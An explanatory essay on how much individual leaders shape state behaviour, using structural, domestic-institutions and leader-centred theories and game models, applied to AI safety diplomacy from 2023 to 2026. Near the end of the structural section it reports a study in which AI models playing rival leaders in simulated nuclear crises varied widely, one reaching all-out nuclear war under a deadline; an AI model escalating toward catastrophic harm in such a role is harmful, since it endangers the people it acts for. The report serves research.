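# Do individual leaders matter in international relations? The theories, and the record of AI safety diplomacy from 2023 to 2026

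## What it means for a leader to matter

International relations is the study of how states deal with one another, including through war, alliances, trade and negotiation. Scholars in the field have long disagreed about how far a state's conduct depends on its leader and how far it depends on the situation any leader of that state would face. Most theories have given more weight to the situation. Kaarbo (2018), in *Personality and International Politics*, describes a field in which structural explanations, whether international or domestic, have dominated and individuals have seldom been central.

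A case from the Seven Years' War (1756–1763) shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (Byman and Pollack, 2001) opens its defence of studying individual statesmen with it. In January 1762 Prussia, under Frederick the Great, was close to defeat. Six years of fighting against France, Austria and Russia had worn down its army, Austrian forces were deep in Saxony and Silesia, and the Russians had sacked Berlin. The allies meant to partition the kingdom and leave a German state no stronger than Bavaria. Then Empress Elizabeth of Russia, who detested Prussia, died. Her successor, Peter III, idolised Frederick. He made peace, called his armies home and soon changed sides. His wife Catherine overthrew him within months, but France and Austria never recovered their advantage, and Frederick kept Prussia intact.

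Byman and Pollack argue that leaders' goals, abilities and failings shape what states want and do, and they call the case extreme but not exceptional. They cite the military historian Christopher Duffy, who remarked that if Elizabeth had lived a few weeks longer, historians would now be explaining Prussia's collapse as inevitable. This is a fair warning about hindsight, but it also applies to those who credit leaders. A historian who knows that Peter adored Frederick, and that peace followed, can just as easily write as if the adoration must have caused the peace.

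### Three places to look for a cause

The usual vocabulary for such questions comes from Waltz's *Man, the State, and War* (1959), which sorts political philosophers' accounts of the major causes of war into three "images". The first image places the causes in human nature and behaviour, such as selfishness, misdirected aggression and stupidity. The second places them in the internal make-up of states, for instance in whether a government answers to the people who would have to fight. The third places them in the system of states, which has no government above it, so each state must look after its own safety.

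Each of the three images covers part of the Russian reversal of 1762. The first image covers Peter's hero-worship. The second covers the Russian autocracy, in which one man could abandon a six-year war on his own. The third covers the coalition, whose members had no common authority that could stop one of them from leaving.

Waltz gave priority to the third image, but he did not think it made the other two redundant. He compared war to bank robbery. Wanting a million dollars does not make a person rob a bank, and some people will never try it however lax the police, but robberies will rise if law enforcement weakens. In the same way, the lack of a world government is a "permissive" cause of war, meaning that wars happen because nothing prevents them. This explains why war recurs, but explaining a particular war also requires its immediate causes, which Waltz wrote must be the acts of individuals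 or of states. So the best-known structural theorist leaves room for a Peter III. But he denied that anyone could judge the importance of such a man's acts, or predict their results, without looking at the system in which he acted. *Understanding Man, the State, and War*, a 2009 article on the book, finds conceptual and logical errors in the steps that led Waltz to his third-image conclusion, and traces them partly to the unsolved problem of how to combine the images.

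Waltz treated the first image largely as a claim about human nature in general. He objected that a constant cannot explain a variable, since the human nature that produced war in 1914 had also produced peace in 1910. Byman and Pollack reply that people differ, and that a first-image theory should be about those differences. For the question of leaders, they are surely right about the subject matter, because Elizabeth and Peter shared a human nature but felt differently about Frederick.

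Many scholars call Waltz's three-way division "levels of analysis". Waltz used that phrase at first but dropped it at his wife's suggestion, because people who think in levels come to think that the choice between them is a matter of taste. Singer (1961), in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, compared the choice of level to the choice of a map projection. A Mercator map becomes more distorted towards the poles and a polar map towards the equator, but each is accurate enough for some purposes. Scholars who study the whole international system have to assume that states behave much alike, and end up treating them as interchangeable. Scholars who study states one at a time tend to exaggerate how different they are.

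Singer compared only two levels, the system and the national state, and the Prussian case shows what analysis at the system level can miss. Russia had the same army, borders and enemy a month after Elizabeth's death as before it. At the system level it looks like the same state, and its change of direction looks like an accident. Perhaps it was, but a scholar working at that level cannot tell.

### A leader effect is a comparison

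To claim that a leader mattered is to compare what happened with something that did not happen. A *leader effect*, then, is the difference between what a state did and what it would have done under another plausible leader in the same circumstances. In symbols, let Y(a, c) stand for the state's conduct under leader a in circumstances c. The effect of having a rather than b is

Y(a, c) − Y(b, c).

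History supplies only one of the two terms, and the scholar has to estimate the other. (Where conduct is not a number the minus sign just means "compared with".)

The size of the effect depends on who b is. If b is an Elizabeth who lived another year, Peter's effect is enormous, since she would almost certainly have fought on. It may be a good deal smaller if b is Catherine, who dropped Peter's alliance with Prussia when she took the throne but did not take Russia back into the war. Her choice is only suggestive evidence, because she faced a different c. She was deciding whether to restart a war after the armies had turned for home, rather than whether to continue one that was nearly won.

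The word "plausible" also matters in the definition because it restricts the comparison to people who could really have held the post, and institutions do much of the work of selecting them. If a party or a court promotes only people who think alike, the leader effect will be close to zero even where the leader decides everything alone. Power over policy is therefore different from effect on policy, and evidence that a leader took a decision personally does not show that a rival would have decided otherwise.

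The political scientist Fred Greenstein drew a similar distinction in *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967), and it is the article's best-known contribution. He separated two questions that people often confuse: whether the outcome would have come about without the action, and whether another person in the same post would have done the same thing. He called these "action dispensability" and "actor dispensability". He added that, strictly, only the actor's personal characteristics may be dispensable, since somebody has to fill the post. As a rough test, he suggested imagining how the other available people would have performed in comparable circumstances, which is the comparison between a and b above.

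A leader can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Russia's withdrawal probably did save Prussia, given how near defeat Frederick was. But if any successor to Elizabeth would have sought peace in 1762, because six years of war had drained the Russian treasury or because Russian ministers wanted Prussia to survive as a check on Austria, then the withdrawal was indispensable and Peter was not. Alternatively, if only Peter would have withdrawn, but France and Austria were too exhausted to finish the war even with Russian help, then the decision was Peter's own but Prussia would have survived without it. Peter himself changed the outcome only if Prussia needed the withdrawal to survive and a different successor would not have ordered it.

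Byman and Pollack make a stronger case that Peter's action mattered than that it took Peter to do it. Their case for his personal importance rests on the contrast between Peter, who worshipped Prussia's king, and the empress before him, who hated Prussia. This comparison is about as close to an experiment as diplomatic history allows, because her death changed the ruler and almost nothing else. But it covers only two rulers, so we can't tell from it what someone else would have done in Peter's place.

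Two cautions in Greenstein's notes apply well beyond this case. The first is that individuals have more scope where the political environment can be reshaped, but a scholar cannot prove that an environment was open to reshaping merely by pointing to someone who reshaped it, because that argument is circular. The second is that a skilled leader alters the circumstances in which he or she later acts, so a scholar who takes the circumstances at one moment as given will underestimate the leader. This problem hardly arises for Peter, who had inherited his situation days before, but it does for a leader ten years in office, whose circumstances include a decade of that leader's own appointments, quarrels and promises.

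Kaarbo, following several earlier writers, considers the debate over whether leaders matter unproductive and wants researchers to study how they matter instead. That is reasonable advice for foreign policy as a whole, since hardly anyone now argues that leaders have no effect at all. It is less helpful to someone who faces a particular negotiation and wants to know whether a change of government will make it fail. That person needs some idea of how much the change would matter and which part of the agreement it would affect.

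### Four things a leader can change about an agreement

A leader may affect whether an agreement is reached, when, on what terms, and how long it lasts. The peace between Russia and Prussia shows that a leader can have a large effect on some of these and little on others.

Whether there would be a peace is the least interesting of the four questions, because the war was going to end somehow. The timing was decisive. If Russia had made peace a year later, there might have been little of Prussia left. The terms seem to have depended most on Peter himself. He gave back the Prussian territory that Russian troops had occupied, and a different emperor who was just as weary of the war could easily have kept some of it. The agreement lasted more because of Catherine than Peter, since she could have cancelled it but let it stand.

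Disputes about leaders often persist because the two sides have different items on this list in mind. A theorist may argue that an agreement was coming in any case, but accept that whoever was in office determined its date and wording. A biographer may prove that a president rewrote the text without showing that the text made any difference. The relative importance of the four also varies from case to case. Delay matters little for a treaty on fishing quotas between friendly neighbours, but it matters a lot when the thing governments want to control is changing faster than they negotiate.

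### AI safety diplomacy as a test

Artificial intelligence is a case of that kind. *AI safety diplomacy* means the talks, declarations and joint bodies through which governments try to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, meaning computer systems that can write software, work on scientific problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments worry that people will use these systems to attack computer networks or develop weapons, and that developers may lose control of them. Companies in a few countries build the most capable systems, but the harm could cross any border, so governments have a reason to talk. The diplomacy grew quickly in 2023 and 2024, when governments held the first international AI summits and several of them founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. It declined in 2025 and partly recovered in 2026. Over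 these years some countries changed leaders and others changed policy under the same leader, so both sorts of comparison are possible. There are few such cases, however, and the technology kept advancing, so c was never quite the same from one year to the next.

Most of what these governments have agreed to is not legally binding. How strongly it constrains a leader may depend on *audience costs*, the domestic political loss a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment.

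Scholars hold three broad views of how much individual leaders affect what states do. On the *structural view*, the distribution of power and the lack of a world government explain most of what states do, whoever leads them. On the *domestic-institutions view*, a country's political institutions and its leader's *supporting coalition* (the groups whose backing the leader needs to stay in office) explain most of it. On the *leader view*, differences between individual leaders change what states do, so the same country, with the same rivals and institutions, would act differently under someone else.

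## The structural view: states in the same position act alike

Waltz gave the structural view its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He wanted to explain why states with very different rulers and governments so often act alike. They arm when a neighbour arms, seek allies against whichever state threatens to dominate, and are slow to rely on promises. He thought the cause was very unlikely to lie inside the states, because their rulers and governments vary much more than their behaviour does.

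### From anarchy to similar conduct

The argument begins with the lack of a government above states, which scholars call anarchy, though an anarchic system can be peaceful for decades. Waltz wrote in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996) that the states in his theory are unitary actors with a single motive, the wish to survive. Anarchy and this motive together lead to self-help, the need for each state to provide for its own defence.

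Waltz borrowed two mechanisms from economics to explain why different rulers would act alike under self-help, even though any of them could ignore the danger. The first is selection. Firms that fail to control their costs go bankrupt, so the surviving firms look as if all their managers cared about costs, whether or not they did. The second is imitation. Waltz wrote that if someone builds a better mousetrap, every other maker of mousetraps will copy it. His military example was the Prussian general staff, which the major continental powers and Japan copied after Prussia's quick victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Britain and the United States did not copy it, which Waltz explained by their distance from the competition.

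He also cited the Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917 with contempt for ordinary diplomacy. Trotsky, their first foreign minister, expected to issue some revolutionary proclamations and then close the ministry. By 1922 Lenin was telling his diplomats to avoid big words at the Genoa conference, during which they signed a treaty with capitalist Germany. This is perhaps the best kind of evidence for the structural view, because Lenin was in charge throughout while Russia's conduct moved towards that of other states.

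In this theory, a state's position is mainly its power relative to other states. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union held similar positions, and both built nuclear arsenals and alliance systems despite their opposed ideologies. All eight American presidents from Truman to Reagan, four from each party, kept troops in Western Europe and kept nuclear weapons ready for use against the Soviet Union. In the notation introduced earlier, the structural view predicts that Y(a, c) − Y(b, c) will be close to zero on large matters like these for any plausible pair of leaders.

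New technology does not change the argument much. In 2000, Waltz called nuclear weapons the greatest of all changes at the level of individual states, but said they altered how states protect themselves and left anarchy in place. Powerful AI would presumably be the same kind of change. The exception would be an AI system that let one state overpower all the others, because Waltz counted a fall in the number of great powers to two or one as a change of structure.

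### What Waltz did not claim

The political scientist Colin Elman asked in 1996 whether Waltz's theory could also explain the foreign policies of particular states. Waltz replied that it would do poorly at that task. A theory of international politics explains why states in similar positions behave similarly despite their internal differences. Explaining why such states behave differently, as a theory of foreign policy would have to do, requires examining those internal differences.

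Waltz made the point with two kinds of market. Under perfect competition, every firm faces the same situation and must do what it requires, so an economist can predict a firm's behaviour without knowing anything about the firm. In 1933 the economists Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson separately showed that firms in a market with only a few large sellers have room to manoeuvre, and that theory cannot predict their behaviour with certainty. Waltz's great powers resemble these large sellers. He also wrote that his theory can explain a state's behaviour only when external pressures outweigh its internal disposition, "which seldom happens".

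Many people who argue from structure do not make this large concession, and the broad form of the structural view goes well beyond Waltz's own position of 1996. On Duck of Minerva, a blog by scholars of international relations, a contributor who wrote a close reading of the 1979 book with Stacie Goddard objects to writers who reduce Waltz's theory to the idea that all states act the same. The contributor replies that, on Waltz's account, anarchy only "shape[s] and shove[s]" states and is one of several inputs into foreign policy.

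Waltz was just as firm that nobody should repair the theory by adding to it. Elman had mentioned Stephen Walt, who argued that states form alliances against threats rather than against power as such. Waltz answered that threats and motives are facts about particular states, so adding them produces a different theory. He didn't object to using them to analyze a particular decision, which he thought required many kinds of information and a lot of judgment. A follower of Waltz can therefore agree that a president's character mattered on a given day and still leave presidents out of the theory. That may be the right way to build theories, but it leaves open how large leader effects are.

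### Why states that want peace may still compete

Anarchy makes cooperation difficult even between governments that do not want to fight. John Herz, a political theorist, described one reason in 1950, which he called the *security dilemma*. When a state arms for its own protection, its neighbours become less safe, because they cannot be sure what the arms are for. They arm in turn, and the first state may end up in more danger than before. Byman and Pollack reject the structural conclusion, but they cite a 1978 article by Robert Jervis as the definitive statement of its premise that even the most benign state cannot be certain how others will act, now or later, and so must take steps to defend itself.

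Jervis also argued that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Fortresses, for example, do not alarm other states. AI fits the second condition poorly, because a system that finds flaws in software can help both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them.

A further obstacle is concern over *relative gains*. Waltz argued that an insecure state, offered a deal from which both sides would profit, has to ask which side would profit more, because the other might turn its larger share into power and use it later. Two states may therefore refuse a bargain that would make both of them richer. Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in 1988. If V is a state's own payoff and W its partner's, the state values the outcome at

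U = V − k(W − V),

where k measures how much the state minds falling behind. Two allies might have a k near zero, while two rivals who expect to fight might have a high one.

### Two games

The room this leaves for individual leaders depends on the payoffs. Suppose two states are developing a dangerous technology, and each must choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. Mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, and mutual racing is worth 2. If only one state races, the state that restrains gets 0, while the one that races gets 5 in the *prisoner's dilemma* or 3 in the *assurance game*.

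| The state's choice | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 in the assurance game | 2 |

Let p be the probability the leader assigns to the other state restraining. Restraint is then worth 4p on average in either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), which exceeds 4p by 2 − p. Since p is at most 1, racing is always better by at least 1. A leader will therefore race however much they trust the other state. Both states end up with 2 when they could have had 4, and replacing either leader with a more trusting one would not help.

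In the assurance game, restraint is better when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p),

that is, when p is above 2/3. A leader who puts p at 0.9 expects 3.6 from restraint and 2.9 from racing, and restrains. One who puts it at 0.5 expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, and races. The two leaders have the same rival and the same payoffs, and want the same things, but their states do opposite things. Here the leader effect is as large as the game allows, and it comes entirely from what the leaders believe.

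Each leader's beliefs also depend on the other's, because each is guessing what the other will do. So a change of leader in one country can start a race in the other. If the new leader has a reputation for hostility, the other country's leader may lower p from 0.8 to 0.5 and begin to race, even though nothing has changed in their own country.

Under Grieco's formula, concern over relative gains can remove this room for belief. Racing alone in the assurance game becomes worth 3 + 3k and restraining alone −3k, while the two outcomes with equal payoffs keep their values. Restraint is then the better choice only if p is above 2/3 + k. A mild concern of k = 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.77. Once k reaches 1/3, no degree of trust can make restraint the better choice, and for any higher k the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

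These results hold when the states choose only once. If the same two states choose repeatedly and each can see what the other did, restraint may survive even in the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that races in one round loses the other's restraint in later rounds. With these numbers, the threat to race for ever after one betrayal is enough to sustain restraint if leaders value the next round at least one third as much as the present one. Beliefs then matter again, since the leader has to judge whether the other side would carry out the threat. But such threats may work poorly in a technology race, because governments can hide research and a big enough lead might mean there is no next round.

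### Leaders have to read the structure

The main objection to the structural view is that a state's position rarely determines a single policy, so someone has to decide which one fits. Kaarbo quotes Margaret Hermann and Joe Hagan, two scholars of foreign policy decisions, who argue that leaders define the constraints on their states based on their own experience, goals and beliefs about the world.

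The games make this objection more precise. If T is the payoff to racing alone, restraint is better when p > 2/(6 − T), provided that T is below 4. When T is 4 or more, no belief about the other side justifies restraint. So a leader has to estimate T as well as p, and a mistake about T can matter more. Suppose a leader thinks there is a one in four chance that racing alone pays 5 and a three in four chance that it pays 3. The average is 3.5, so restraint is better only if p is above 0.8. A second leader could read the same intelligence reports and think the two values equally likely. The average is then 4, and that leader should race however trustworthy the rival is.

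The payoffs also depend on what the state wants, which is not always just survival. Byman and Pollack distinguish status quo states, which are content with things as they are, from revisionist states, which want territory, influence or prestige and sometimes risk their own security to get them. They add that some status quo states keep their defence budgets low and manage to reassure their rivals, which should be reckless if the structural argument is right. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of how scholars compare AI with nuclear weapons, mentions Barnhart's work on the role of prestige in the Soviet-American space race. If landing on the Moon first was worth a great deal in itself, T was higher than security alone would suggest.

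The *neoclassical realists* accept part of the objection. Like Waltz, they begin with relative power, but they add that a government's perceptions and domestic politics affect how it responds to pressure from outside. This is more believable, though Kaarbo finds their account of perception badly underdeveloped. She cites James Goldgeier, who observed that Walt made perceptions and motives important in his theory of alliances but left their origins to case-by-case study.

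Defenders of the structural view reply that leaders can misread their position but will suffer for it. A leader who restrains in a prisoner's dilemma gets 0. Then either the state learns, a leader who understands the situation better takes over, or the state declines. Over time the misreadings should disappear, so theorists can safely ignore them.

The reply fits the Bolsheviks and the armies that copied Prussia's, but the punishment is often slow or does not come at all. Waltz himself observed that few states die while many firms do, so selection must work more weakly on states. Russia abandoned a nearly won war in 1762, remained a great power, and took a share of Poland ten years later. Peter III did lose his throne, but to his wife and the palace guards rather than to a foreign enemy.

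The structural reply is weakest in the assurance game. Suppose two leaders each put p at 0.5, though either would gladly have restrained if sure of the other. Both race. Each sees the other racing and concludes that the suspicion was justified, so neither corrects the mistake. Each also gets a payoff of 2, more than the 0 that a trusting leader would have got. Only a trusting leader who meets a suspicious one does badly, so if anything leaders learn to be suspicious. The structural reply therefore works only where leaders' beliefs made little difference to begin with.

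### The rivalry over AI

Recent writers on the United States and China have made the structural argument, sometimes almost in Waltz's words. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) begins its account of strategic competition with the lack of a central authority over states. On this account, states put their own strength first out of necessity rather than a desire to dominate, and so they try to preserve their relative power. AI matters because it could shift economic power by automating labour and could let one state dominate its rivals militarily. The paper warns that states may race for these advantages in ways that destabilise relations between them.

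It is harder to establish that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Capri (2026) says in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that it is one, at least for military AI, because both countries would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of falling victim to the other. But that fear would produce the same behaviour in an assurance game where p is low. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would race even if it were sure the other would hold back. An article in China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, comes closer to claiming this. It argues that the rivalry is worse than a security dilemma because neither side merely wants to preserve the status quo, and both hope to exploit the opportunities the technology creates.

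Other work gives reasons to think that T is low, especially for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build it would defeat itself. A state falling behind might think it rational to attack the leader's project before completion. The leader might also lose its lead, since perfect secrecy is impossible and even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. The survey of nuclear analogies describes one proposal to lower T on purpose, under which each side could attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, so that neither would dare to bid for dominance alone. The survey also reports a 2022 model that combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with features of patent races, in which nobody knows how far off the prize is and the first to reach it gains most. The patent-race features raise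 T, while the risk of catastrophe lowers it. All these writers could accept Waltz's premises about anarchy and survival and still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about the technology.

If the game is closer to an assurance game, modest diplomacy could have a real effect. Another article in China-US Focus applies Herz's dilemma to AI governance and recommends crisis channels and notices of risk to make miscalculation less likely. Its author says the aim is not to establish trust. But a leader in the game only has to put p above the threshold, not like or admire the other side, and a working crisis channel might help with that.

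The conduct of the two governments does not fit the prisoner's dilemma very well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence, and doubts that either has consistently raced. China has not obviously talked or acted in public as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. The United States has allowed Nvidia, the American chip designer, to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd if the two are in a race that depends so heavily on computing power. A defender of the structural view could answer that China may be racing in secret, or that Waltz never expected every decision to fit his theory. Both answers are fair, but the second makes the theory much less useful for predicting AI policy.

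Two studies find partly domestic causes for states' behavior. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes a security dilemma in which each country sees the other's advances as a potential threat. The success of ChatGPT, an American chatbot, made China anxious about falling behind, as a structural theorist would expect. It also raised fears about ideology and regime security, and China responded with rules on generative AI meant to preserve stability at home. Competition with America cannot explain those rules by itself, because they addressed a domestic danger. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025, and argues that geopolitical rivalry alone cannot explain why their approaches diverge. The three use similar words, such as "safety", but connect them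 to different ideas. That difference matters for any joint declaration, although official texts are better evidence of how governments describe their policies than of what they will do in a crisis. Şahin (2026), in *Algorithmic bipolarity*, applies neoclassical realism to military AI.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) is the most direct attempt to hold the structure constant and vary the leaders. It had AI models from different companies play the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. Under the same structural conditions, outcomes differed radically depending on which models were playing, and the paper presents this as a challenge to the structural prediction that states with similar capabilities behave similarly. The result shows that capabilities need not determine the outcome. But the models had not risen through a party or an army, and no voters or generals could remove them,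 so it is weak evidence of how much real leaders differ. One result also supports the structural view. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed below all-out nuclear war in the open-ended scenarios but reached it twice when the game had a deadline.

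## The domestic-institutions view: leaders answer to those who keep them in office

Real leaders, unlike the AI models in those simulated crises, can lose their jobs. The domestic-institutions view begins with the power to remove a leader and the power to refuse to carry out an agreement the leader has signed. Depending on the country, voters, a ruling party, a few generals or the palace guard hold these powers.

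### What a negotiator can deliver

In 1978 the leaders of the main industrial democracies met in Bonn and struck an unusually specific bargain. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. They kept nearly all of these promises, though the oil decision took effect late. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) traces the bargain to divisions inside each government. In each country a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but was losing the argument at home. Chancellor Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus, but he acted reluctant to the end and "let himself be pushed" into it.

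Putnam compared a head of government to a player at two tables, with foreign counterparts at one and parties, agencies and interest groups at the other. A deal has to be acceptable at both. He called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's *win-set*. He used "ratification" to mean any domestic decision an agreement needs, whether or not there is a vote. In this sense, ratification fails if trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has negotiated.

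Suppose countries X and Y are dividing 100 units. X's parliament will approve any deal that gives X at least 40, and Y's will approve any deal that gives X at most 70, so any deal that gives X between 40 and 70 can pass. Now suppose Y starts to require a two-thirds majority, and its parliament will approve only deals that give X at most 55. The range shrinks to between 40 and 55, which helps Y. If Y then requires unanimity and its limit falls to 35, no deal can pass. Tight constraints at home are therefore a bargaining advantage until they prevent agreement. Dictators can sign almost any deal, but they lack this advantage because they cannot plausibly say that their parliament would never accept it.

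The size of a win-set depends partly on what people at home would lose if the talks failed. Most Americans would usually lose little, so Putnam expected the United States to make fewer international agreements than smaller, more dependent countries, and to drive harder bargains. The Constitution narrows the American win-set further by letting 34 of the 100 senators block a treaty. But negotiators can widen their own win-sets. Carter's White House offered wavering senators inducements such as public works projects to vote for the Panama Canal Treaty.

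In the assurance game, a leader restrains only if the probability p that the other side will restrain is above 2/3. The two-table picture adds that p depends on the other side's domestic politics as well as its intentions. Putnam distinguished *voluntary defection*, where a government cheats, from *involuntary defection*, where it means to keep its word but cannot get the agreement approved at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. So p is the probability that the other side is sincere multiplied by the probability that a sincere counterpart could deliver. A leader who puts these at 90% and 70% should put p at 0.63 and race. Better personal relations between the two leaders could raise p only slightly, because most of the doubt is about the other country's legislature.

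Few international agreements on AI have needed a legislature's vote, but they still need ratification in Putnam's loose sense. A government that promises to have the most capable models tested for dangers needs either the cooperation of the companies that build them or the power to compel it.

### How many supporters a leader needs

Putnam took the domestic groups as given. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, offered a more general account of what such groups can demand. It defines the *selectorate*, of size S, as the people with some say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition*, of size W, as the people whose support the leader needs. In a simple two-candidate election W is about half of S. A one-party state that holds rigged elections may have a selectorate of millions and a winning coalition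 of a few hundred officials and officers.

Leaders in this theory want to stay in office, and they spend public money to keep their coalition content. They can buy private goods, such as contracts and licences, which only supporters enjoy, or public goods, such as peace and clean water, which everyone enjoys. Suppose a programme costs 60 and is worth 3 to each person in the country. If the leader instead divides the 60 among W supporters, each gets 60/W. Ten supporters would get 6 each and prefer the money, while 1,000 would get 0.06 each and prefer the programme. The preference switches at W = 20, and the leader's own tastes don't affect the calculation.

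The ratio W/S also affects supporters' loyalty. A supporter who helps a challenger into office can't be sure of a place in the new coalition. If the challenger picks members of the selectorate at random, the chance of a place is W/S. That chance is 1% when a coalition of 10 is drawn from a selectorate of 1,000, and 50% when a junta of 10 is drawn from 20 officers. A supporter with a 1% chance will tolerate a lot of failure before deserting, which is why a dictator may survive a lost war that would drive an elected prime minister from office.

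An agreement that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe is close to a pure public good, so the theory predicts that leaders with large coalitions will value it more. This is probably too simple, because a few companies bear most of the cost of safety rules, and Putnam noted that the groups with the most at stake tend to have special influence over ratification, in democracies as well as elsewhere.

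The theory's clearest implication about leaders is that replacing one should disturb policy less in a democracy than in a dictatorship, because successive democratic leaders depend on some of the same people. Any two groups of 60 people from the same 100 voters share at least 20 members. For bare majorities of 51, the guaranteed overlap is only two, though rival parties usually court many of the same undecided voters. Two groups of 10 may have no one in common, so a coup can replace everyone whose wishes counted.

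### Changing the leader but not the coalition

Testing this requires some way to tell a new leader from a new coalition, since they often arrive together. Write Y(a, k) for a state's conduct under leader a with supporting coalition k, holding other circumstances fixed. If b takes over with a different coalition m, the total change is

Y(b, m) − Y(a, k) = [Y(b, m) − Y(b, k)] + [Y(b, k) − Y(a, k)].

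The left bracket is the coalition effect and the right bracket is the leader effect. When John Major succeeded Margaret Thatcher in 1990, the Conservatives stayed in power, so the left bracket was about zero. When Labour's Tony Blair succeeded Major in 1997, both brackets could be large.

*Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura 2016) introduced CHISOLS (Change in Source of Leader Support), a dataset that sorts successions in this way. Its first release covered 2,412 leaders between 1919 and 2008 in all 169 countries with more than half a million people (McCaig 2016, *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition*). Later versions run to 2018. The coders first establish who led each state and when power changed hands, then which groups the leader needed in order to keep power and use it. They record a change of coalition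 when those groups differ from the ones the predecessor needed. The yearly count published by the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, leaves out minor changes and new coalitions that lasted 30 days or less.

The coders can't directly observe which groups a leader needs, so they rely on proxies, mainly the leader's party in a democracy and the type of regime elsewhere. These proxies work well for Major and Blair, but less well for a leader who keeps the party's name and replaces its voters. The Russian successions of 1762 fall long before the period covered, but coders using these rules would probably have recorded a change of coalition when Catherine took the throne from Peter III with the help of the guards, and none when Peter inherited it from his aunt, even though his accession brought the larger reversal of policy.

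On average, the coalition that keeps a leader in office does seem to matter. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) examines bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. In nondemocracies, alliances were more likely to break early after a leader with a different coalition took over. The study found no such increase in democracies, even though their frequent changes of leader might be expected to make them unreliable allies.

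Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, studied votes in the United Nations General Assembly, which are useful because nearly every country casts many of them every year. Such studies use a country's votes to place it on a scale relative to other countries, then measure how far it moves. Changes of coalition again shifted nondemocracies' positions more than democracies'. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found the same pattern in economic sanctions. They argue that democracies are steadier because the way they select leaders gives those leaders less incentive to change course, and the rules for making policy give them less opportunity.

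Trade policy was the exception, since a new coalition made change more likely in democracies as well as in nondemocracies. This may be because tariffs affect particular industries and regions that a party has promised to protect. AI safety diplomacy resembles an alliance in its subject, but its politics may be closer to those of trade. A few firms have a great deal at stake, and a new government can usually drop a declaration without asking the legislature. The alliance results therefore don't show that democracies will keep their AI commitments after an election.

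*International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency in the United Nations General Assembly*, by DiLorenzo and Rooney, reports that the effect of a change of coalition on UN voting persisted across a wide range of security threats, economic dependence on other states and socialisation by them. This is evidence against the structural objection that strong outside pressure should override domestic effects. But a state under threat can change its vote on a resolution without touching its defences, so rivalries between states, where a mistake does more harm, provide better evidence. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) reports that the probability of a rivalry ending rises dramatically when one of the rivals changes coalition.

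The results for democracies are also a problem for the leader view. An election that brings in a new party replaces both the leader and the coalition, so if alliances, votes and sanctions hardly change, the effects of both must usually be small or cancel out. An average over dozens of democracies can still hide a few large effects, and the United States may be an exception. In *Book Talk*, a 2023 interview, Mattes discussed the finding that democracies are more consistent than people generally assume, even when a country moves from Obama to Trump to Biden. But *Stability or Change?*, a study from the University of Gothenburg, cites earlier research in which American alignment with Western states at the UN fell under the first Trump administration, though it was unclear whether the fall would last. The outcome measures are also coarse, since an alliance that survives an election counts as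 unchanged even if the new leader has told the allies not to rely on it.

The results for nondemocracies do not fully separate the effect of a leader's supporters from the effect of the leader's own beliefs either. When officers overthrow a socialist president, the new ruler has different supporters and, very probably, different beliefs. If we compare such a coup with an orderly succession inside a ruling party, any effect of the new ruler's beliefs is attributed to the change in supporters. The orderly succession also understates how much leaders can differ, because the party chose the successor.

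### Why the finalists resemble each other

Gautam Mukunda built a theory on that last point in *Indispensable* (2012). Most institutions evaluate possible leaders for years before giving them the top post. Party colleagues, voters in smaller elections and cabinet ministers watch them and drop those who seem unsound or strange. The candidates who remain are so alike that it matters little which of them wins. Mukunda called such leaders *filtered*. Unfiltered leaders reach office by another route, such as inheritance, fame, wealth or a sudden crisis. Nobody has removed the unusual ones, so unfiltered leaders should have larger effects, good or bad.

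A filter on who becomes leader can greatly reduce the differences between leaders. For example, if possible leaders were spread evenly on a scale from 0 (always conciliatory) to 10 (always hostile), two picked at random would differ by 3.3 points on average. If a party promoted only people between 4 and 6, two of its leaders would differ by 0.67 points on average, a fifth as much.

Mukunda compared American presidents and found that those with little experience of high office tended to rank near the top or bottom of historians' lists, while experienced ones were mostly in the middle. Abraham Lincoln, who had served a single term in Congress, is near the top. The pattern is suggestive, but a national crisis can both bring outsiders to power and make them look great or terrible. Historians might have little to say about Lincoln if he had governed in a quiet decade.

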